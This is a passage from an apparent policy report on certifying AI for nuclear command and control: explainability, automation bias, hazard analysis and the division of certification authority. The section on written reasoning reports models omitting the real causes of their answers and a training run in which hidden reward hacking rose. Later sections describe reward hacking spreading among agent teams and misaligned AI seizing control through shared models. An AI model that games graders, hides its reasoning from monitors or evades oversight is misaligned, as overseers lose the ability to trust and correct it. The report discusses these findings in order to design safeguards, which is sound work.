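Some people would judge a system only by how often it is right, without requiring explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands them. An experienced radar operator may recognise a false track without being able to explain how. If an opaque model made half as many mistakes as an inspectable one, insisting on the inspectable one would cause avoidable errors.

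Explanations can also do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A false alarm could therefore be more dangerous if it came with a fluent explanation.

The argument from performance is convincing where people can measure performance, as they can with drugs. It is much weaker for missile warning, where nearly all the attacks in a test would be simulated and a model might have learned to recognise the simulation.

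Explanations could help mainly during development. If an explanation program highlighted the background of a simulated image as the basis for a model's output, and not the missile, a designer with weeks to investigate might discover that the model was using a shortcut, but an officer with three minutes probably would not. A certifier could therefore require developers to use explanations to search for hidden faults without displaying any to the officer.

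### Explanations and wrong answers

Much of the evidence on whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and about half also saw explanations based on the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

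| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a gain of about seven points, so they don't prove that explanations are useless. But the clinicians had a fair chance to notice the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

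The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from the language model GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without the reasoning.

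Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. However, the second analysis left out cases where the AI's help had made more difference.

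The results for wrong answers matter most for a warning system. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it used the standard format (30.6%). When it instead gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. A display that ranked possible causes of an alarm might mislead officers more often than one that gave a single answer, even though it showed them alternatives.

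The effect also depends on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first choice differed from the AI's suggestion could switch. Among those without AI experience, text explanations led to the most mistaken switches, at 73.3%. Among those with experience, the figure for text was only 36.9%, and bar charts were the worst format, at 59.0%. The researchers did not test these figures statistically, but the figures are a good reason to try any explanation on the officers who will use it.

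Explanations seem more useful when they expose a disagreement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to question an AI decision if its visual and written explanations conflicted. A warning display could therefore show the model's stated reason next to the raw sensor reading. If the text described a rising plume and the radar panel was empty, the officer would see the conflict without needing to understand the model.

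### Automation bias among experts and cadets

Automation bias can affect even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

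| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The sample was small, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is presumably more often than hospital software would be.

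There is less evidence from soldiers, but it is more encouraging. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

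In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of 516 trials, and the public did so in 9.0% of 1,592. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed the trials with wrong advice separately, adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, and found that the advice misled the cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. A standard for operators should use the second measure, because testers could improve results on the first by adding more trials with correct advice.

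Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates the distrust. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so the cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis used 516, so it appears to have included trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

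Distrust can kill people, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the testing as unfinished. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A nuclear certificate would be a much stronger endorsement, so certifying a system might make officers slower to notice its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* similarly suggests that participants may have followed an AI system's advice partly because they assumed somebody had already validated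 it.

The cadets had more AI training than the public, but the study cannot show that training made the difference. The public survey also took place three years earlier. Identifying aircraft for course credit is far less stressful than judging a nuclear attack. The study also did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. In early warning, that could mean overlooking a real missile.

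A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on the same task. People with the least AI experience were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. One short course might therefore leave officers overconfident in AI. Simple warnings seem to help. Across three experiments with a fictitious medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they reduced the influence of a biased AI.

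An organisation's habits also matter. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after automated systems failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

A language model produces its written reasoning in much the same way as its answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes what determined the answer. The reasoning still looks like the most useful kind of explanation, because an officer or a certifier can read it.

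In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that omitted the real cause.

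Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

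If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but it shows how a well-meant penalty can remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it.

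A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

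A certifier can use a model's written reasoning as grounds to reject the model. If the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat the test, or cites a radar track that does not exist, the model should fail. Reasoning that shows no such problems should not count towards approval. The certifier could also require a training record showing that no reward or penalty was applied to the reasoning, and refuse to consider the reasoning if the developer cannot produce one.

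### Requirements that could fail a system

Almost any developer could claim to meet the goal "The system must be explainable." Three narrower requirements would let testers fail a system, although the numbers here are only illustrative.

The first requirement is that an officer can trace every alert to its source data within 20 seconds. The display would have to show the original reading from each sensor that contributed, the time of the reading and the programs that had changed it since. For a model that reads text, it would have to show the original passages. Testers would time how long the officer takes to find the right reading, rather than how long the computer takes to produce its logs, because a computer can produce 500 pages of logs in a second. They would include alerts that came from test data, as in the 1979 NORAD false alarm, and alerts from a single sensor while another was switched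 off. The system would fail if any alert lacked a complete trail.

The system should also state its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a model rates each of 200 objects as 90% likely to be harmless. If the ratings are accurate, about 180 of the objects will be harmless, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 170. A tester who found only 150 should fail the model. But if 90% of all objects were harmless, a model could pass by giving every object the same 90% rating. The requirement must therefore also set a minimum ability to tell harmless objects from dangerous ones.

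Testers could not check a stated probability of nuclear attack against real attacks, because there are none to count. The probability would also depend on how likely war seemed before the alarm. A better display would show how closely the data match a launch and how closely they match known harmless events, and leave people to judge the likelihood of war. Testers could check the comparison with harmless events against real records, but would still need simulations for large attacks.

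Finally, operators should have to show in trials that they reject planted errors. They would need to catch about 60 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they reject at least 95%. Operators who missed 8.3% of errors, as the cadets did, would have less than a 1% chance of doing so. The result could supply the officers' figure in an event tree if the planted errors resembled those that get past the sensors.

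The details of these trials matter a great deal:

- Operators could catch every error by rejecting every alert, so they must also accept a stated share of the genuine ones.
- Planted errors should be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids, so a trial full of mistakes could make operators look too vigilant. If one alert in 100 were wrong, 60 errors would take 6,000 alerts, or 200 for each of 30 officers.
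- Some errors should come with convincing but false explanations. There is a precedent in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, whose researchers gave physicians faulty explanations without telling them.
- Some tests should leave out an alert that the system ought to have raised, to measure errors of omission.

Testers could have half the officers work with the explanation and half without it. If the explanation did not help officers catch more errors, or slowed them too much, the certifier should remove it from the display. Testers could also have officers record their own judgement before seeing the model's, which would take a few seconds but might preserve some independence.

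Officers would know that they were in an exercise and might be more sceptical than in a real crisis, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. A team that accepts false alarms in a calm exercise has failed, regardless of how it might perform under pressure.

### Where an opaque model could be acceptable

An opaque model is easiest to accept where people can check its output by other means before anyone relies on it. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and in weapon safety and security. If a model generated a design for a new component, engineers could spend months analysing and testing it without knowing how the model had produced it. Similarly, if a model searches code for flaws, a reviewer can confirm each one it reports. In either use, a model's failure to find a problem would not justify skipping a check.

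An opaque model could also be acceptable for predictive maintenance, if crews kept doing their regular inspections and compared its predictions with the parts that actually failed. A program that only ranks possible missile tracks could use one too, as long as officers could open the sensor data behind each track.

An opaque model should not confirm an attack, remove a track from the display or recommend a launch. Officers and leaders might have only minutes to act on its output, and nobody could measure its performance on real cases in advance. It also should not decide whether a launch order is authentic, because cryptography already provides an exact check that an examiner can read line by line.

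Summaries for a head of state are a harder case, because an aide could also write a misleading one. A language model might reasonably draft a summary in peacetime, when staff have hours to compare it with the sources. In a missile attack conference, it should supply only statements that link to their original data and that a named officer has checked. Any statement the officer has no time to check should be left out of the briefing.

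## Integration risk: when sound components make an unsafe system

Integration risk arises from where and how people connect and use a component, even when the component meets its specification. A warning program, for example, could make few errors, resist intruders, keep working through jamming and show officers the evidence behind every alert, yet still make a mistaken launch more likely.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident of this kind. Following instructions for a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software, working as designed, fired a live missile instead.

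Engineers usually examine a complex system one part at a time and then combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, don't affect one another through feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be studied two parts at a time. A command post is unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, an officer who has worked beside an accurate AI program for a year may check the radar less often than the officers in the original trials.

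### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and blamed two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, so operators have little time to step in. Perrow thought nuclear weapons and military early warning had both properties.

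Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear forces. *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be perfectly safe. Backup devices often hide common-cause failures, one failure quickly leads to others, and people protect their own interests instead of learning from near-accidents. One dangerous episode in Sagan's work involved no broken equipment. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went ahead with a routine test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific, which was dangerous because of its timing. Arms Control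 Wonk points out that it was fortunate Moscow had no warning satellite in orbit at the time.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed their safety to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. Sagan doubted that such practices had made nuclear forces safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he warned that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed how it deployed its arsenal.

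The historical record does not settle the dispute. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences. They reject Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, partly because no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

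But the reply to Perrow relies on unusually favourable cases. The organisations that La Porte and Roberts studied had nearly complete technical knowledge and stable processes, and nuclear-armed states are giving up some of both as they replace old equipment with software. Carriers also have a safe option that warning officers lack. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing, because sending an aircraft round again is almost always safe. For a warning officer, dismissing a real attack may leave the state unable to retaliate, and passing on a false warning may start a war. Integration accidents may be avoidable, but a good record under the old system is weak evidence that the new one will avoid them.

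### Hazard analysis when nothing has broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A controller, whether a person or a program, can be in perfect working order and still issue a dangerous command if its picture of the situation is wrong. Such a command destroyed the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

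Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the commands that would be unsafe, and the circumstances that would make them so.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its missile defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. The agency had joined sensors, computers and interceptors from separate programmes, each with its own safety effort. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the analysis with a fictional system. Its computer enables firing only if an operator has given permission and at least one track is active.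 Operators can choose when old tracks expire, but if they switch off every expiry option, tracks stay active forever. An accidental permission would then enable firing with no threat in the sky, even though every part was working as specified.

The same method applies to an AI warning aid. Suppose a country buys a program that meets its requirements to assess infrared data within two minutes and stay within a strict limit on errors. Officers used to take eight minutes to do the same work.

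| Invented timeline | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect heat | Minute 0 | Minute 0 |
| Officers have an assessment | Minute 8 | Minute 2 |
| Conference with the leader begins | Minute 9 | Minute 3 |
| Radar can confirm or contradict the warning | Minute 10 | Minute 10 |
| Leader receives a recommendation | Minute 14 | Minute 8 |

The conference lasts five minutes with or without the aid. Without it, the radar result arrives while people are still deliberating, but with it, the leader has a recommendation two minutes before the radar can show that no missiles are coming. The country has no rule about waiting for radar because the old procedure was slow enough not to need one. In the hypothetical event tree for accidental launch, losing the second sensor's check would make a mistaken launch a thousand times more likely.

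An analyst using STPA would start with two losses: a launch on a false warning and a failure to carry out a genuine order. The control structure would run from the sensors through the aid and the officers to the leader. Pereira and colleagues list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the analyst could apply them to the officers' recommendation:

- **Missing:** the officers make no recommendation during a real attack.
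- **Wrong:** they recommend a launch when there is no attack.
- **Badly timed:** they recommend a launch before the radar could have detected anything.
- **Stopped too soon:** they stop updating the recommendation, so the leader never hears that the radar found nothing.

The analyst would then ask why officers might recommend a launch too early. The display might show "confirmed" when only infrared data had arrived, or commanders might praise the fastest crews in exercises. To prevent this, a rule would bar officers from making any recommendation until radar data had arrived, or until minute 12 if the radar had been destroyed. The display would show when radar data was due. Testers could run the whole chain with real crews and fail the system if any crew recommended a launch before the rule allowed it. A missile from a nearby submarine would need an earlier cut-off, and the aid might be unsuitable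 for that case.

More alerts can use up the time that a faster program saves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Stanislav Petrov, the officer who dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983, facing dozens of high-confidence AI alerts at once. If 30 alerts arrived in ten minutes, an officer would have 20 seconds for each. If the officer needed all 20 seconds to trace an alert to its source, the display could still pass a test with one alert, but with 30 it would leave no time to judge the evidence.

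STPA also has limits. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found every accident sequence that older methods found, and many more, but they are its advocates. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a system meets a numerical limit on accidental launches. Pereira and colleagues consider an assessment complete once analysts have examined every command in the diagram, but the diagram will omit any connection nobody knows about.

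### Connections from outside nuclear command

Some of the connections most likely to be missing involve equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share. In one of Lin's scenarios, a state lets an AI system attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear strike is coming. The AI system would then add to nuclear risk even though it is not part of any nuclear system.

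A state could also endanger its own nuclear forces in this way. Suppose an AI program allocates capacity on a satellite that carries both battlefield video and missile warnings. In a conventional war, it prioritizes the video, as its specification requires, and delays a warning by 90 seconds. A certifier who looked only at NC3 equipment might never examine the program. Any software that can disable or slow a shared system should therefore have to meet nuclear requirements for that function, whichever service owns it.

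This would cover a lot of software. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more networks and sensors feed into them or could. He wants officials to map how AI in these outside systems might influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and to report the results to senior leaders.

AI-processed intelligence can reach a leader by many routes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread among connected AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent's mistake can enter a message, a shared memory or a stored document, and other agents may then treat it as fact.

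Repeated summaries of the same report can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose leaders put the odds of an imminent attack at 1 to 100, and each independent report of missile crews preparing to fire multiplies those odds by five. Three such reports would bring the odds to 125 to 100, a chance of about 56%. But if three agencies' AI tools had all summarised the same report, the odds should be only 5 to 100, a chance of about 5%. The leaders could be badly misled even if every summary were accurate. Each summary should therefore identify its original source, so that an officer can count sources instead of documents.

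### One model at many points

A state might use the same AI model to sort missile tracks, summarise intelligence and reroute messages. Each copy could pass its own tests, but a hidden flaw or a successful intrusion might affect all three at once.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, looks at this danger in armed forces generally. Officers and soldiers can question an order, delay it or refuse it, so a corrupt order does not automatically spread. If obedient machines replace them, a hacker, a disloyal insider or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could control a large force by compromising very few points. Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, all taken from nuclear command:

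- integrity of command, so that forces act only on genuine orders
- containment, which limits how much of the force any one point can reach and avoids a single shared vulnerability
- soundness of command, which checks the order itself, for example by requiring a second person's agreement

Containment could become a simple threshold for nuclear systems, under which no model may serve in two safeguards that the certifier counts as independent. A state that used a model to sort infrared data could not use it, or another version built from it, to check the radar. Using models from different suppliers would help, but less than the number of suppliers suggests, because competing models can make the same mistakes. Torges expects commanders to support integrity and containment, which protect their control, but to resist soundness checks, which restrict what commanders can do.

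Connected AI agents can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. They were allowed to hand in working code and accept a failing result, or to point out that the test was wrong.

When agents built on an OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Tests of single agents would have given almost no sign of this. Catching the cheats did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected".

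Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody is publicly known to use teams of agents in NC3, so the results matter sooner for agent teams that might write or test software for weapons laboratories and factories. A certifier should test the agents in such a team together, with a cheat planted in their shared record.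 Starting each task with new agents might also help, because most of the carry-over to new problems disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

Factual errors can spread in a similar way. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows that a single falsehood can become a false consensus among AI agents, and gives a condition for its early growth:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β measures how readily a falsehood passes along each connection, ρ(A) how densely the agents are connected, and δ how quickly they correct it. If every agent has the same number of connections, ρ(A) equals that number. With invented values of 0.1 for β and 0.5 for δ, a falsehood would spread among agents with six connections each, because βρ(A) would be 0.6, which is more than δ, but it would die out among agents with four. Reducing the number of connections can therefore stop a falsehood from spreading even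 if no agent becomes more accurate. In the experiments, detecting a falsehood did not reliably contain it unless the system also isolated it or undid the work that relied on it.

### Updates and new surroundings

An improvement to one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose a warning model scores each heat source for danger, and separate software raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.7. The old model scores one in 1,000 harmless heat sources above that threshold. A new version ranks heat sources more accurately but gives higher scores overall, so one in 100 harmless sources now exceeds 0.7. If the developer tests only the ranking, the new version will pass with a better result than the old one. But with 1,000 harmless heat sources a year, the system will raise ten false alarms instead of one.

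An unchanged component can become unsafe when it is used in a new setting. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked well until customers took the cars on ferries. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could remove the disabled cars. Similarly, a program certified to brief staff in peacetime might become dangerous if a commander began using it during a missile attack conference.

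### Matching the requirements to the use

Making a maintenance program meet every requirement for a missile warning system would be wasteful. In its proposed risk framework, the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes AI that models how warheads age from AI that supports warning or decisions. The modelling is mostly internal to the Department of Energy and carries less operational risk, although a poorly secured model could leak weapon data. Warning and decision support require quick judgements with serious consequences. The federation wants stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence, and recommends testing AI with operators in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

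Scientists may have months to find an error in a warhead model, but the error can still be harmful. A certifier should therefore ask how much damage an error could do and how long people would have to catch it.

Lin offers five principles for such decisions:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
2. Officials should judge AI together with the rest of a state's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities.
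3. States are unlikely to agree on limits for AI in nuclear systems, because they could not verify them.
4. A state can reduce the risks from its own use of AI by limiting that use.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

Under the second principle, the same program may need different thresholds in different countries. A state that plans to launch vulnerable missiles before they are hit has only minutes to detect a false alarm. One that relies on hidden submarines can wait, so an error in its warning program is less dangerous.

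The fourth principle is the most useful to a certifier, because a state can act on it without anyone else's agreement. Lin looks for low stakes, time for review, a clear way to check the answer, experience with similar commercial uses, the ability to carry on without the AI, and an independent means of limiting the damage if it fails. Certifiers can compare proposals by counting how many of these conditions each one meets, but they should not use that count to decide whether to approve a proposal. An AI strike adviser that resembled a successful commercial product would still have no record of correct answers to be tested against. For urgent uses with grave consequences, certifiers should require each of three conditions: a clear way to check the answer, time for review, and the ability to carry on without the AI.

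The table applies the thresholds to four uses.

| Threshold | Maintenance scheduling | Modelling of ageing warheads | Missile warning aid | Strike recommendation in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Compare predictions with parts that fail | Compare results with past tests and new experiments | Limit both false alarms and missed attacks | No real cases to measure |
| Intrusion | No path into critical software | Strong protection for design data | Independent search for sabotage | At least as strict as for warning |
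| Loss of the tool | Crews keep up regular inspections | The work can wait | Officers take over at once | Staff can advise without it |
| False data | Known source for maintenance records | Known source for training data | Independent sensor must confirm | Advice depends on every warning and intelligence source |
| Explainability | Basic record | Months for scientists to check | Officers can trace alerts in seconds | Minutes to challenge a complex judgement |
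| Integration | Check who else uses the schedule | Check that the model does not replace experiments | Test the whole chain with tired crews | No realistic test of the whole chain |

A program can become subject to stricter requirements without any change to its code. When a maintenance scheduler only suggests which pump to inspect, a mistake does little harm. If commanders let the same scheduler decide when to take missiles out of service, it could take 40 of them offline in the same week while working exactly as specified.

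### Functions closed to AI

Some people would keep AI out of certain functions regardless of its test results. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, takes the broadest position and would prohibit AI throughout NC3. She credits the safety record so far to simple, conservative engineering, argues that nobody can justify trusting AI enough, and thinks NC3 almost never needs it. Shanahan does not go as far, but would consider prohibiting AI outright where studies showed that its combined effects were too dangerous.

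A prohibition is practical to inspect because an inspector only needs to find out whether a model contributes to a function, which is much easier than measuring how well the model performs in a nuclear crisis. It also avoids the risk that people will trust a model too much because it was certified. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that such tools could contribute to unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control.

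The best argument against closing a function to AI is that people make mistakes too. If an AI system misread half as many warnings as tired officers did, excluding it would make a mistaken war more likely. A rule that applied regardless of test results would also commit officials to ignoring evidence that could save lives. AI can also support human control. Lin suggests using it to flag, for human review, concerns about people with access to nuclear weapons, or to recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

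This is a convincing objection to a ban on all AI in NC3. A program that spots a failing radio or points officers to a suspicious sensor reading can be tested and, if necessary, ignored. The objection is much weaker for strike recommendations in a crisis, because it depends on somebody being able to show that the AI gave better advice. There is no set of past nuclear crises with known right answers to test it against. A model could win 10,000 simulated wars, but the results would depend on the simulator's assumptions about how frightened leaders behave. Officials who banned AI from recommending strikes would therefore not be ignoring good evidence, because these tests could not provide it.

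Machines should also be barred from carrying out launch orders, because automating this step would remove the last people who could question a plainly unlawful order. A machine might carry out orders more reliably than a crew, which would help meet the "always" half of the always/never rule, that weapons always work when their use is authorized. Many governments already promise human control of nuclear use, but a prohibition would have to be more specific. For example, a model that ranks three strike options has made a recommendation, even if the display calls it "analysis".

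### When to certify again

A certificate applies to a system in particular surroundings, so a change in either can invalidate it. Pereira and colleagues considered old behaviour, the effect of changes, and the risk of reusing equipment in a new environment. They also updated their control diagrams as the missile defence system changed. Certifiers of nuclear systems could use similar triggers:

- **A changed component:** developers alter the model, its training data, its instructions or the software that interprets its output. Urgent security patches would need a faster review.
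- **A new connection:** the system receives data from a new source or sends its output to a new user.
- **A new use:** people rely on the output for a decision that the original assessment did not cover.
- **Changed working conditions:** a command cuts staff, shortens a procedure or stops practising the manual fallback.
- **A shared model:** another safeguard begins to use the same model or supplier.
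- **Contrary evidence:** an exercise, an accident or a near miss shows that an assumption was wrong.

Small changes can add up without setting off any of these triggers, so certificates should also expire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends periodic, independent reviews of nuclear systems and everything related to them. It warns that AI may have undermined assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

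Repeating every test after every change would be slow and might discourage useful repairs. Certifiers could avoid much of this retesting by writing their assumptions into the certificate. For the imaginary warning aid, they might write that four trained officers are on duty, that radar data arrives by minute 10, and that nobody recommends a launch until the radar has reported or, if the radar has been destroyed, until minute 12. If the command reduced the team to three, examiners would need to repeat the crew trials but not the search for sabotage in the code. Until the new trials were finished, the command would have to restore the fourth officer or switch the aid off.

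## Who should set the thresholds and who should check them

A certificate for the imaginary warning aid would be worth little if nobody could make the command switch the aid off when it ran short of trained officers. Somebody needs that authority, and preferably has no reason to avoid using it. Running a threshold involves four jobs:

- deciding how much risk is acceptable, such as one false alarm in ten years
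- writing a technical standard that should keep the risk that low
- testing a particular system against the standard
- granting exceptions when a system falls short but its owner wants it in service anyway

Suppose one office sets the acceptable rate of false alarms, writes the standard, runs the tests and grants exceptions. Its new warning program is two years late and fails the test for false alarms. The office could repair the program, but it could get it into service sooner by accepting twice as many false alarms, rewriting the standard, choosing easier test data or granting itself an exception. Outsiders would see only that the program had a certificate.

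### How the United States divides the work

No single American office does all four jobs, but under the Department of Defense's surety instruction, each military department writes the design criteria for its own nuclear weapon systems, conducts the safety studies, and certifies the equipment, software and crews. Each department also has to modernise and maintain those systems. In the Air Force, the Safety Center, which certifies software, is separate from the offices that buy missiles, but both answer to the same secretary.

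NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, provides a check from outside the Pentagon. Its role comes from the department's order *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Pentagon.

| Job | Who does it | Check from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding acceptable risk | The Pentagon and NNSA, jointly | The Nuclear Weapons Council handles disputes |
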